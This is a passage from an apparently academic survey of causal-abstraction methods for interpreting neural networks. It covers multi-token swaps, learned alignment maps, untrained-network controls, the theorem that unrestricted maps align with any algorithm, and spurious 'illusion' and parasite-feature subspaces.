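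The same reasoning applies to X+Y, since 18 dimensions can carry both numbers before the model adds them. A high score for X+Y is evidence of addition only if X and Y have become harder to swap separately. The middle layers fit this pattern, so the case for an early X+Y step is reasonable. The agreement between ranks adds little support, because accuracy may already have levelled off by 64 dimensions. The researchers tried ranks from 4 to 32 only for X and the total.

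They also conclude that the middle layers represent different quantities for different inputs, and then group the inputs by the algorithm that fits them. An average score alone does not establish this conclusion, because a model that partly merged X and Y on every input could produce the same imperfect averages.

Rank is even less of a constraint in their other task, evaluating short logical expressions, which has only 64 possible inputs. The hidden states for these inputs differ along at most 63 directions, so a 256-dimensional subspace can contain all of the differences, even though the joint state has 11,520 dimensions. The candidate variables' scores began to differ only at layer 10.

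### Swapping several tokens in larger models

Studies of larger models have found cases where intervening at one position is not enough, mostly by copying whole hidden states. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) gave Llama-3.2-3B five worked examples of a task, followed by a new query. In one test, the source examples put a word in capitals and the base examples repeated it. A swap counted as successful if the model performed the source's task on the base's query. The replacement states were averages over ten source prompts, which preserves what the prompts share and weakens information about individual words.

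Swapping a single position did not transfer the task at any of the 28 layers, although a probe at the last example token identified the task perfectly. Swapping the output tokens of all the examples at layer 8 transferred the task in 94% of cases, and swapping all the example tokens transferred it in 96%. Swapping only the input tokens transferred it in 0%. Swapping one to three output positions had no effect, while swapping ten transferred the task in 10% of cases and swapping all of them in 90% on average.

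This looks like the majority network, with several examples indicating the same task. Adding noise to the last example token did no damage, which also suggests redundancy. But the 96% comes from a favourable pair of tasks. Across all 56 ordered pairs, swapping the output tokens transferred the task in only 16.7% of cases. The single-position tests also covered only the last example token and the first query token, not the final token, where the model produces its answer. Replacing every example token at layer 8 comes close to replacing the examples themselves, so a high score does not show that the intervention isolated a variable for the task.

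An experiment on images controls its inputs better. Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, showed models three coloured squares in a row or column and asked for the colour of the square on a given side of another. Qwen2-VL-7B represents the image as a 12-by-12 grid of tokens, and each square covers four tokens. The researchers swapped the states of the left and right squares, using a source image that kept the colours the same, so that the edit changed only information about their order.

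Exchanging the tokens of the squares alone did not reliably change the answer at any layer, but exchanging them together with the strips of background around them did, from the input of the language model up to about layer 24. Probes could also read the order from the background tokens. Information about an object's position therefore extends well beyond the object's own tokens, and a sweep over those tokens alone would miss much of it. The researchers measured the probability of the target answer instead of counting matches. They also copied whole states, so the experiment does not show how few dimensions would be enough to change the answer.

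### Learning which tokens to swap

Testing every combination of tokens soon becomes impractical. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a second network to choose the tokens. This network takes as input a description of the variable, such as "the country of a city", and the model's hidden states on the base and source inputs. It then pairs base tokens with source tokens at a fixed layer and adjusts the subspace to the variable.

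The HyperDAS paper tests its method on RAVEL with Llama-3 8B and a 128-dimensional subspace. It compares HyperDAS with the version of DAS that also trains on pairs in which the output should stay the same, and applies that version at the last token of the name. The table gives the Cause score (the chosen attribute changes) and the Iso score (other attributes stay the same) as percentages at the best layer between 10 and 15.

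| Type of entity | Fixed token, Cause / Iso | HyperDAS, Cause / Iso |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 55.8 / 77.9 | 70.8 / 93.9 |
| Nobel laureates | 56.0 / 93.5 | 55.4 / 95.1 |
| Occupations | 50.7 / 88.1 | 50.4 / 99.1 |
| Physical objects | 85.0 / 97.9 | 92.7 / 97.2 |
| Verbs | 74.3 / 79.6 | 93.0 / 98.9 |

HyperDAS averaged 84.7%, compared with 76.0% for the fixed token, and selected more than one token 53% of the time. It is unclear how much of the gain came from the extra tokens, because HyperDAS also adapts the subspace and can choose a better single token.

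Letting the search choose tokens gives it new ways to score well without finding the variable. On RAVEL, the second network could detect the attribute queried in the base prompt and swap an effective site only when the output should change. Sun and colleagues block this shortcut by hiding that part of the prompt from the network.

They also penalise pairing one source token with many base tokens. On occupations, they compared versions trained with no penalty, a moderate penalty and an excessive one. All three scored about 94% when the swap could blend several tokens. Without a penalty, the method copied the last token of the source's name into most of the base prompt. With an excessive penalty, it blended all the hidden states. Both of these versions failed when the researchers required one-to-one pairs of tokens. Oddly, for three-token city names, even the successful method usually read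 from the last token in the source but wrote to the second-to-last in the base.

An error in the choice of tokens can also make a variable look spread over several positions. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the released code of CausalGym, a benchmark of linguistic tasks, passes the base and source positions to its interventions in the wrong order. On 19 tasks, this made the code read the wrong token for 12–100% of the training pairs. They reran these tasks on five small models with a one-dimensional swap along the difference between the two classes' average states. Correcting the order raised the swap's median effect from 58–78% to 96–98% of the effect of copying the whole state.

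### When the rest of the network compensates

A network can also compensate for an edit at one site. Cui and colleagues removed the information about order from the image tokens by replacing the squares with isolated ones and the background with a blank image. Accuracy fell sharply but stayed above chance. Exchanging the squares' tokens alone now changed the answer in layers 11 to 20, so the language model had built its own representation of the order. The sites where an exchange works can therefore depend on what the researcher has already removed.

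The best-documented example of redundancy is GPT-2 small's handling of sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Each attention layer has several heads, and three "name mover" heads help to produce the right name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that deleting all three reduces the model's preference for the right name from 2.57 by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Deleting all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

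Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, explain why scores for single components do not predict joint swaps. For two components A and B,

joint effect = effect of A + effect of B + interaction

If A and B are two of the copies in the majority network, their separate effects are zero and the interaction is the entire joint effect. The researchers measured one name mover in GPT-2 in two ways, using a second prompt with no repeated name. Restoring the head's normal output in a run on that prompt raised the score by 2.58, while replacing its output in the normal run lowered the score by only 0.29. The head therefore looks essential or nearly dispensable depending on which prompt the rest of the network runs on.

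Heads that behave similarly may not be copies. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that three of the four backups most similar to the name movers had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were intact. The effect of a different backup grew from 0.05 to 0.31 when they were not intact. Adding sites can weaken a joint intervention. Replacing the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered the score by about 4.8, but replacing all 144 lowered it by only 3.7, because the remaining heads, when left in place, push towards the wrong name once the circuit is disrupted.

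Mueller and colleagues applied DAS jointly to four heads of this circuit, in layers 7 and 8, to look for the position and the identity of the repeated name. Swapping learned subspaces gave prediction errors of 2.20 for position and 2.08 for identity, compared with 2.45 and 2.82 for swapping whole heads. This supports a joint encoding, although the improvement for position is small.

Gong and colleagues describe compensation by dormant backups that become active when the main heads are gone, but Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the opposing components are active all along. They studied true-or-false judgements in four models and gradually moved one or two central neurons from the base's value to the source's. The contributions of most later components changed roughly in a straight line, whereas a component that switches on should stay flat and then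 jump. Of 81 components, 52 counteracted the central neurons, 16 reinforced them, and 13 showed no reliable slope. Lines fitted at three settings also predicted the contributions at settings in between, although other smooth curves might do so too.

On either account, accuracy can understate a site's importance. Ahmad and colleagues found that completely swapping the central neurons removed 53 to 57% of the models' preference for the right verdict. In Llama-3-8B, swapping a single neuron reduced the preference from 7.78 to 3.67. This is still positive, so on average the model kept the base input's verdict. IIA could count most such swaps as failures, even though swapping one neuron removed more than half of the preference.

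## Alignments that succeed on untrained networks

An alignment can score poorly even though the network uses the variable, or score well even though it doesn't. To check for the second error, researchers can repeat the search on an untrained network, whose weights still have their random starting values. Its hidden states depend on the input, but its answers are no better than chance, so it can't be using the variable to solve the task. If an alignment still scores well there, the search itself has produced the score.

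The untrained-network control still fits the alignment to the targets, unlike the random subspaces in Alpaca, and removes only what the network learned in training. If the trained and untrained networks both score 100%, the trained network's score is not evidence that it uses the variable, although it may.

### Rotations on wide random networks

Geiger and colleagues ran this control in the paper that introduced DAS, using random networks and the hierarchical equality task, in which the four objects together make up 16 numbers. DAS gained nothing on small networks, but gained more as the hidden layers grew far beyond 16 neurons.

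A likely reason is that a wide random layer computes more functions of the input for the search to combine. Each neuron computes a random weighted sum of the inputs and sets negative results to zero. Sixteen such neurons do little more than mix the inputs, but in a much wider layer, some combination of neurons may come close to computing "the first two objects are equal". A rotation can isolate that combination, provided that later layers also respond to it in the right way. Optimizing the rotation then replaces part of training, although the network's weights stay frozen.

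Restricting the search to linear subspaces therefore does not fully prevent false successes. Narrow tasks on language models may also give the search many ways to fit the data. The price task varies only three amounts of money, while Alpaca's hidden state has 4,096 dimensions. An untrained control on that task would count as a false success only if its accuracy exceeded the majority baseline of 66%.

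### Maps more flexible than a rotation

The theory of causal abstraction doesn't require a rotation. The general swap uses any invertible function φ, the alignment map:

h_new = φ⁻¹(φ(h_base), with k coordinates replaced by those of φ(h_source))

Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of map in 2025. The identity map leaves the hidden state as it is, so the swap copies individual neurons. The linear map is the usual rotation. Their nonlinear map is a reversible residual network, or RevNet. A RevNet layer splits its input into two halves, a and b, and computes

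a′ = a + F(b)

b′ = b + G(a′)

where F and G are small neural networks. Subtracting G(a′) from b′ recovers b, and subtracting F(b) from a′ recovers a, so the layer is invertible whatever F and G compute. Adding layers or widening F and G makes the map more flexible.

### Why an unrestricted map always succeeds

Sutter and colleagues proved that if φ can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with every network that meets five conditions:

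| Assumption | Where it holds |
|---|---|
| The possible inputs form a countable set, so they can stand in a numbered list. | Text and digital images, but not inputs made of arbitrary real numbers |
| Different inputs give different hidden states at every layer. | Transformers with random weights, with probability 1 |
| At every layer, each possible answer has some hidden state that leads to it, even if no input produces that state. | Language models in practice, for nearly all tokens |
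| The network has room to give each variable its own coordinate, in the order of the algorithm, with one coordinate per layer left over. | Large networks and small algorithms |
| The network solves the task. | Trained networks only |

The second condition holds for random transformers because two hidden states could be identical only if some weight took one exact value, which has probability zero. For trained networks the evidence is empirical. In a trained equality network, no two of 1.28 million sampled inputs had the same hidden state, and repeating the test with ten seeds gave the same result.

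The conjunction task gives a small example of how the proof works. Its four inputs, numbered 1 to 4, are (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). An untrained network with two hidden neurons maps each input to a different hidden state but outputs "false" for all four. The variable to swap is p, the first value in each pair.

Let φ map the hidden state of input i to the code (i, i), so either coordinate alone identifies the input. With input 2 as the base and input 3 as the source, swapping the first coordinate gives (3, 2). No input produces this code, so φ⁻¹ can map it to any unused hidden state. The algorithm takes p = 1 from the source and q = 1 from the base, and predicts "true". The researcher therefore defines φ⁻¹(3, 2) as an unused hidden state at which the network happens to output "true".

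The same trick works for all twelve pairs in which the base and source differ. In the other four pairs, the swap replaces an input's code with itself, so the network still outputs "false", which is correct for three of them. The alignment therefore scores 15 out of 16, or 0.94, on an untrained network. If the network solved the task, the score would be 1.

The full proof extends this lookup table to infinitely many inputs and several layers. There are more real numbers than inputs, so each coordinate can hold a unique code for every input. Because networks are continuous, a hidden state that clearly favors one answer is surrounded by a region of states that give the same answer, and this region has enough unused points for every mixed code. The theorem also assumes that the network solves the task, which handles the runs that a swap leaves unchanged. It therefore doesn't formally apply to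 untrained networks, but its construction fails on them only in those runs.

With such a map, sweeps over rank and layer are uninformative. One coordinate is enough to identify the source and one remaining coordinate is enough to identify the base, so the rank curve would jump to 100% at k = 1 and stay there until k = d − 1. Every layer of the site map would look equally good. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related formal point that exact agreement between a network and an algorithm under interventions does not establish where the network represents each variable.

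The theorem proves only that a suitable map exists. It doesn't guarantee that gradient descent can find the map from a limited sample, or that a map fitted to some inputs will work on others. Sutter and colleagues describe their construction as an extreme form of overfitting. A real RevNet is smooth and has a limited number of parameters, so they needed experiments to find out how much of the problem remains in practice.

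### The equality task again

Sutter and colleagues repeated the equality experiment with all three maps. Their networks had three hidden layers of 16 neurons and solved the task with over 99% accuracy. The nonlinear map was a ten-layer RevNet. They trained each alignment with ten seeds and scored it on unseen pairs.

| Alignment map | The two equality hypotheses | Identity of the first object |
|---|---|---|
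| Identity | Generally the lowest scores | About 50% |
| Rotation | Far lower at layer 3 than at layer 1 | About 50% |
| RevNet | Close to 100% at every layer | About 50% |

The rotation reproduces the decline in accuracy across layers that Geiger and colleagues found, but the decline disappears with the RevNet. A researcher using the rotation would therefore see a reason to prefer layer 1, while one using the RevNet on the same network would not.

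Rank and the flexibility of the map also interact. With a one-layer RevNet at layer 1 of a trained network, the average score rose both when the researchers swapped more dimensions and when they widened the RevNet. Since one dimension is enough for an unrestricted map, the rise with rank partly reflects the limits of a small RevNet. The rank at which such a curve levels off therefore does not measure how many dimensions the network uses for the variable.

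On untrained networks, the most flexible map scored over 80% at layer 1 for the hypothesis with both equalities, where guessing gives 50%. This was the best score from five seeds, with eight dimensions per variable. As training progressed, simpler maps gradually reached high scores too.

In untrained networks, later layers were easier to align than earlier ones, the reverse of the pattern for rotations in trained networks. Later layers may be easier because fewer random layers separate the edited state from the output. An untrained control at one layer therefore can't replace a control at another.

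### A computation inside the map

The RevNet's success at layer 3 is the clearest sign that the map itself contributes to the accuracy. No rotation can score above 75% for the left equality at that layer, because the network has no layers left to combine the source's value with the base's.

The missing step takes place in φ⁻¹. Let u be +1 if the left pair is equal and −1 if it isn't, and define v the same way for the right pair. The correct answer is "true" when uv is +1. Suppose the last hidden state is (uv, u). The readout answers "true" if the first number is positive. It ignores the second, which is left over from the left equality.

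The map φ(h₁, h₂) = (h₂, h₁h₂) recovers u and v, because multiplying uv by u gives v. Its inverse turns (u, v) back into (uv, u). φ is not invertible where h₂ is zero, but some invertible maps of the whole plane agree with it on the four states that occur.

| | u | v | Hidden state (uv, u) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | +1 | −1 | (−1, +1) | false |
| Source | −1 | +1 | (−1, −1) | false |
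| After swapping u through φ | −1 | −1 | (+1, −1) | true |

The algorithm also predicts "true", since both pairs are now unequal. No linear subspace can produce this result. The difference between the source and base states is (0, −2), and projecting it onto any direction raises the first number by at most 1, from −1 to 0, which is not positive. The nonlinear swap works because φ⁻¹ multiplies the source's u by the base's v, and the network only reads off the product.

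A score near 100% at layer 3 still means that the trained network's last hidden state contains enough information to recover each equality, although the network no longer uses the equalities separately at that point. In an untrained network, the map must also compute from the scrambled objects whether they are equal.

### Networks with a known algorithm

In most experiments, nobody knows which algorithm the network really uses. Sutter and colleagues got around this by training networks to use a particular one. The networks received six objects in three pairs. With A, B and C standing for "the first pair is equal", "the second pair is equal" and "the third pair is equal", the correct answer can be written in two ways:

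(A and B) or (B and C) = B and (A or C)

One algorithm computes "A and B" and "B and C", then checks whether either is true. The other computes B and "A or C", then checks whether both are true. The researchers assigned 12 of the 24 neurons in the second layer to each variable of one algorithm. They performed swaps on these neurons during training and adjusted the network's weights until the outputs matched the algorithm. They then froze the network and tested it for both algorithms. The second-layer results were:

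| Algorithm the network learned | Algorithm tested | Rotation | RevNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A and B) or (B and C) | The same | About 1.00 | Near 1.00 |
| (A and B) or (B and C) | B and (A or C) | About 0.75 | Near 1.00 |
| B and (A or C) | The same | About 1.00 | About 1.00 |
| B and (A or C) | (A and B) or (B and C) | About 0.65 | About 1.00 |

The rotation identifies the right algorithm in both networks, but the RevNet does not distinguish between the networks and reaches perfect interchange intervention accuracy even for an algorithm that training did not target. This is stronger evidence against flexible maps than the results on untrained networks, because here the network has learned the task.

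However, the comparison favours the rotation because the training placed each variable in its own set of neurons, the easiest case for a linear search. On a network with an onion code, the rotation would fail for the true variable as well.

### Untrained language models

The second main experiment used Pythia models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Pythia is a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. The task was to complete sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana".

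The hypothesised algorithm has one yes-or-no variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first. If the source's giver is named first, swapping the source's value into the example should change the answer to "Kristi". The researchers counted only the two names as possible answers, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. They intervened at the middle layer and swapped half of the hidden dimensions.

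Only the two larger models learned the task, but a RevNet aligned perfectly with the untrained versions of all four. The trained versions of the two smaller models scored lower than their untrained versions. Sutter and colleagues suggest that these models' hidden states became concentrated in a few directions late in training, which made the necessary information harder for the RevNet to extract.

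This complicates the use of an untrained network as a baseline. Random weights preserve most of the information in the input, whereas training can remove whatever the task doesn't need. Subtracting the untrained score from the trained one gives a negative result for the small models, which provides no useful information about the variable.

The checkpoints of the 410-million-parameter model show how map complexity matters over training. The model began to solve the task at around step 3,000.

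| Alignment map | Score during training |
|---|---|
| RevNet, 8 layers | Near 100% throughout, including before training |
| RevNet, 4 layers | Mostly high, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| RevNet, 1 or 2 layers | Reaches 100% later in training |
| Rotation | Rises with the model's own accuracy and is near 100% only at the end |

The dip may come from a phase in which the model's predictions depend mostly on word frequencies rather than context. As the model learns, the map needed for a perfect score becomes simpler. The rotation's score follows the model's ability, as one would expect if the model gradually learned a linear code for the variable. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally.

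The results did not hold for every training run when the researchers repeated the experiment on five versions of the 410-million-parameter model with different random seeds. One version never learned the task, and for another that did, even the RevNet found no good alignment. They attribute the second failure to poor training of the map, since they lacked the computing resources to tune its settings extensively.

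### New names and new objects

In the main Pythia experiment, no sentence appeared in both the training and test data, but the same names could. When Sutter and colleagues used completely different names for the test, the results for the trained and untrained networks separated:

| 410-million-parameter model, new names | Rotation | RevNet |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | No alignment | No alignment |
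| Trained | Fairly high | 100% |

The poor transfer to new names is therefore specific to the untrained network. Its map had probably learned how to handle particular names, much like the lookup table in the proof. The trained model represents the order of the names in a way that generalises to names outside the map's training data. Sutter and colleagues conclude that generalisation should play a crucial role in such analyses, because it can distinguish a map that describes the network from one that has memorised training patterns.

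The equality task shows why this test is not always enough. Its objects are random vectors, so the map has seen almost none of the objects in the test pairs, yet the alignments on untrained networks still scored over 80%. Equality is a smooth enough rule that a RevNet can learn it and apply it to new vectors, whereas an untrained language model gives unrelated hidden states to unrelated names. The same problem appeared in the networks with a known algorithm, where the RevNet's high score for the wrong algorithm was also on unseen inputs.

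A test on new values detects a map that has memorised its examples, but not one that has learned to compute the variable on its own. Detecting the latter requires new inputs on which the map's computation fails while the network's still works, and it isn't obvious in advance how to change the inputs to achieve this.

### A hypothesis that stayed at chance

The RevNet did not find an alignment for the hypothesis that the equality network stores the first object. Its interchange intervention accuracy stayed near 50% at all three layers, although the theorem implies that a suitable map exists or nearly exists. Sutter and colleagues investigated why.

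Poor generalisation could not be the whole explanation, because the RevNet also failed to fit the training data. The score never exceeded 55% on the usual 1.28 million training samples. With a training set of only 1,000 samples, the RevNet could memorise them, and the score on those samples rose above 99%.

They also measured how close together the network places different inputs. The table gives the smallest distance they found between two inputs, depending on whether both equalities have the same values.

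| | Same equalities | At least one equality differs |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.085 | 0.16 |
| Layer 1 | 0.00057 | 0.011 |
| Layer 2 | 0.00045 | 0.012 |
| Layer 3 | 0.00033 | 0.015 |

By layer 3, the network has moved the closest pairs of inputs with the same equalities about 250 times closer together, but the closest pairs with different equalities only about ten times closer. The first object's identity is still present in principle because no two states coincide, but a smooth map would have to magnify tiny differences enormously to use it.

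So the failure shows that the network has nearly discarded the identities of the objects. A map of limited flexibility can still separate some hypotheses that an unrestricted map cannot. But which hypotheses it can separate depends on the map's capacity and the number of training samples, neither of which is a property of the network.

### The search can succeed late

A low score can also come from stopping the search too soon. For the untrained 31-million-parameter Pythia model, the RevNet's training loss plateaued between about 4,000 and 6,000 steps, then suddenly fell. The scores followed the same pattern, staying low for a long time and then jumping. Sutter and colleagues compare this to grokking, in which a network suddenly improves after seeming to have stopped learning for a long time.

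With two million training examples in batches of 256, a full run takes about 7,800 steps, so the drop came more than three quarters of the way through. A researcher who stopped at step 5,000 would have reported that the untrained network could not be aligned, and the trained network's score would have wrongly looked convincing by comparison.

In their equality experiments, the researchers stopped training when the result had not improved by at least 0.001 for five epochs. At their batch size, five epochs are 1,000 steps, half the length of the Pythia plateau. A longer search might have raised some of the low scores, including those for the first object, but the tasks and maps are different, so the comparison doesn't show that they stopped too early.

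The two smaller Pythia models needed 64-bit arithmetic and a learning rate ten times higher before the search converged. A fair control therefore needs at least as much tuning as the search on the trained network, although researchers have less incentive to tune a control they hope will fail.

### Which limit to put on the map

Sutter and colleagues call the underlying problem the non-linear representation dilemma. A linear map can miss a variable that the network encodes nonlinearly, while an unrestricted map can succeed for any variable. They see no principled way to choose a level of complexity between the two, and recommend linear maps only where there is reason to believe the variable is encoded linearly.

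The restriction to linear maps may matter little for pretrained language models. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that no such model was then known to use a nonlinear representation of a causal variable. But most searches in these models could only have found linear representations, which weakens this support. The paper also describes a parallel debate in neuroscience, where some researchers consider arbitrary linear maps between brains and models too permissive and others consider them too restrictive. The results from Geiger and colleagues' wide random networks give some support to the view that linear maps are too permissive.

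Researchers who used probes faced the same problem earlier, since a flexible probe can learn a task instead of reading the answer from the network. One response was the control task, in which the researcher keeps the network and its inputs but retrains the probe on arbitrary labels. Its accuracy on those labels measures how much the probe can memorise. As Sutter and colleagues point out, the CausalGym benchmark had already applied this idea to interventions in 2024.

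For an alignment map, a control task would assign arbitrary target outputs to the swaps. An unrestricted map would score about as well on these as on the real targets. A control task also uses the trained network's own hidden states, which may be harder to align than the random ones in an untrained network. But arbitrary targets can be harder to learn than a simple rule such as equality, so a map that can't memorise them could fail the control task and still be flexible enough to compute the real variable by itself.

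Another approach from the probing literature is to report how the score changes with the complexity of the probe. The Pythia results already have this form. Before training, a RevNet needs several layers to reach a near-perfect score, and by the end of training, a rotation comes close to that score. Reporting how the score changes with complexity is more informative than reporting a single score from either map, but the researcher still has to decide how much complexity is too much.

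The 2026 paper *Parasite Features* is more favourable to flexible maps. It recommends trying them when rotations fail on difficult tasks, as long as researchers check whether the resulting causal pathway is spurious. Its example of a spurious pathway is an alignment in which the subject's gender controls whether the verb is singular or plural.

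## Subspaces that join two unrelated directions

A rotation can also succeed for the wrong reason, even at rank 1 and on a fully trained network. This requires one direction in the hidden state along which the inputs differ and another along which a change would alter the output. Swapping values along a line between these directions turns a difference along the first into a change along the second, even if the network never connects the two.

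### An addition network without a carry

Suppose a network adds two-digit numbers correctly without using a carry. At one site, its hidden state consists of two numbers, (a, b). The value of a is 2 when the ones digits add up to 10 or more and −2 otherwise, but no later layer reads it. The value of b is 0 for every input, but later layers would raise the answer by ten if b were above 1 and lower it by ten if b were below −1.

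The base is 27 + 64 = 91, which has a carry, so its state is (2, 0). The source is 18 + 11 = 29, which has no carry, so its state is (−2, 0). An algorithm that uses a carry outputs 81 after the swap.

| Swap | New state | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Along a | (−2, 0) | 91 |
| Along b | (2, 0) | 91 |
| Along the diagonal (0.71, 0.71) | (0, −2) | 81 |
| Whole state | (−2, 0) | 91 |

The source differs from the base by (−4, 0), and the component of this difference along the diagonal is (−2, −2). Adding it moves b to −2, which lowers the answer by ten. Exchanging base and source turns 29 into 39, also as predicted. If both inputs have the same carry, the swap changes nothing and the answer stays correct. The diagonal therefore reaches an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% for a variable that the network does not use, and it would reach the same score on unseen pairs.

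The rank curve would not reveal the problem. If the site also has inert dimensions, a subspace of any rank from 1 to d − 1 can include this diagonal and leave out the other one. With balanced, independent pairs, accuracy is 50% at rank 0, 100% from rank 1 to d − 1, and 50% at full rank. A site that really stores the variable alongside another variable can produce the same plateau.

### Disconnected and dormant directions

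Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described this effect and called it an interpretability illusion. In their terms, the direction a is causally disconnected, because changing it never affects the output. The direction b is dormant, because it hardly varies on real inputs but would affect the output if it moved. They proved that the push is strongest when the swap gives both directions equal weight, as the diagonal does, and that it then passes on half of the difference.

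They expected to find such pairs among the hidden neurons of MLPs. In GPT-2 small, an MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons but writes its result into a residual stream of 768 dimensions. At least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activity therefore have no effect on anything later.

Makelov and colleagues tested how GPT-2 completes sentences like the one about Mary and John at the store. The variable was whether the repeated name comes first or second in the opening clause. They trained one DAS direction on the hidden neurons of the layer-8 MLP, which earlier research had found almost irrelevant to the task, and another on the residual stream after that layer.

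| Swap at the last token | Preference removed | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden neurons of the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The middle column gives the share of the model's preference for the right name that the swap removes, and a value above 100% means that the preference reverses on average. In the MLP, the learned direction has a sizeable effect, although replacing all the neurons has none in the intended direction. Most of the effect vanishes without the disconnected part. In the residual stream, removing the corresponding part makes little difference. (No direction there is invisible to all later layers, so Makelov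 and colleagues removed the part that the three name mover heads ignore.)

The test sentences used new names, objects, places and a new template, so the MLP direction was not a memorised pattern. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random ones of similar scale and added only the effect of the swap to the real MLP's output. DAS then found a direction that reduced the preference even more. This suggests that such directions depend on the MLP's place in the network, between the heads that write the position and the heads that read it, rather than on anything the MLP has learned. The researchers therefore expect to find such a direction in almost any MLP between two components that exchange information through the residual stream.

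Raising the rank does not rule out spurious subspaces. Adding directions that do not vary with the feature to a spurious direction gives a spurious subspace of higher rank, because the swap barely changes the activation along the added directions. With 100 dimensions, the MLP subspace removed 62% of the preference and reached an IIA of 13%, slightly more than the single direction.

Alternatively, the MLP may represent the name's position in two subspaces whose effects cancel. Similarly, both diagonals in the addition network may store the carry, with later layers responding only to the difference between them. Makelov and colleagues consider such cancellation possible but unlikely, because it would have to be nearly exact in one MLP after another, including MLPs with random weights.

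### Can a faithful direction fail the same test?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion", mainly because a direction the network uses can also have a large disconnected part. The inputs and earlier layers determine how hidden states vary, and nothing keeps this variation out of directions that don't affect the next layer.

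A toy network from the original paper illustrates this. It turns an input x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second number plus the third, which is x. The third number carries the signal, but a swap along (0.71, 0.71, 0) also produces the source's output, even though it leaves the third number unchanged. If x is 1 in the base and 5 in the source, the swap changes the base's hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 5.

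Wu and colleagues split the axis of the third number into a part that affects the output, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a part that does not, (0, −0.4, 0.8). Using only the first part raises the output from 1 to 1.8, which is 20% of the full effect. This test would therefore class the axis as an illusion, although everyone accepts it as faithful.

The 80% loss arises because the effective part is shorter than a unit vector. Makelov and colleagues swap along the line that this part spans, which requires rescaling it to unit length. The new state is then (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5. Rescaling therefore removes the loss here, whereas Wu and colleagues expect it to increase the loss. The spurious direction also passes the rescaled test, because the effective parts of both directions lie on the same line. The test therefore cannot distinguish the two directions in this network, which supports the reply's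 conclusion by a different argument.

Makelov and colleagues had already noted that describing the toy network's hidden layer in rotated coordinates makes the supposedly illusory direction the one that carries the signal. Their case in GPT-2 therefore relies on treating MLPs and the residual stream as separate parts with separate functions. Wu and colleagues consider both descriptions correct, because a network that computes x − x + x copies its input in two ways.

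In their reply, Wu and colleagues also question the evidence. GPT-2 gets about 92% of these sentences right, so they regard an IIA of 4% as a failure to find anything. They add that the measure of preference can mislead, because lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 would remove about half of the preference without changing any answer. In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues had changed where GPT-2 XL places landmarks, but they trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the training may only have found a direction that returns the source's answer.

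The objection about IIA is fair for a map of sites, where this MLP would score close to zero, but it is less convincing as a reason to dismiss the effect. GPT-2 prefers the right name by an average of 3.3 in log odds, or about 27 to 1, and removing 46.7% of the log odds leaves about 6 to 1. Several components with effects of this size could together change the answer.

The two groups agree on the residual stream. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search at the last token, IIA was 11% after layer 7, about 70% after layer 8, 45% after layer 9 and 2% after layer 10. Makelov and colleagues recommend running DAS in the residual stream because information from earlier components cannot bypass a swap there. They also recommend checking more than the effect on the output, and such checks turned out to be necessary in the residual stream too.

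### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter et al., 2026) describes a broader class of spurious successes. A parasite feature joins a discriminative direction, which separates the inputs into two groups, to a steering direction, which controls the output, although the network does not use one to set the other. The network may use the discriminative direction for some other purpose, and other inputs may activate the steering direction. The pairs in the earlier dispute are the special case in which the discriminative direction is disconnected and the steering direction is dormant.

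The difficult part of the definition is "does not use one to set the other". Sutter and colleagues offer two conditions, either of which should normally be enough to satisfy it. The first is that the two directions concern unrelated properties of the data, such as a subject's gender and a verb's number. The second is that the directions do not interact inside the network, so moving along the discriminative direction does not change the threshold for steering.

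Their main theorem concerns invertible linear maps, which can stretch and skew the hidden state as well as rotate it. Swapping one coordinate of such a map gives

h_new = h_base + [r · (h_source − h_base)] w

where r is the direction the map reads from and w the direction it writes to. In a rotation, r and w are the same unit vector. In a general linear map they need only satisfy r · w = 1, so the map can read the discriminative direction and write along the steering direction with any strength.

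The theorem needs three conditions:

- Along the discriminative direction, one group of inputs lies above δ_d and the other below −δ_d.
- Moving a state above δ_s along the steering direction produces one output, and moving it below −δ_s produces the other.
- The directions are not parallel, and gap / spread > (max + δ_s) / (2δ_d).

Here gap is the smallest distance between any natural state and a steering threshold, spread is the largest difference within a group along the discriminative direction, and max is the largest distance of any natural state from zero along the steering direction.

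The last condition guarantees that a workable amplification λ exists. A swap between groups moves the state by more than 2δ_d × λ along the steering direction, which must be enough to cross the far threshold from any starting point. A swap within a group moves it by at most spread × λ, which must be too little to cross a threshold.

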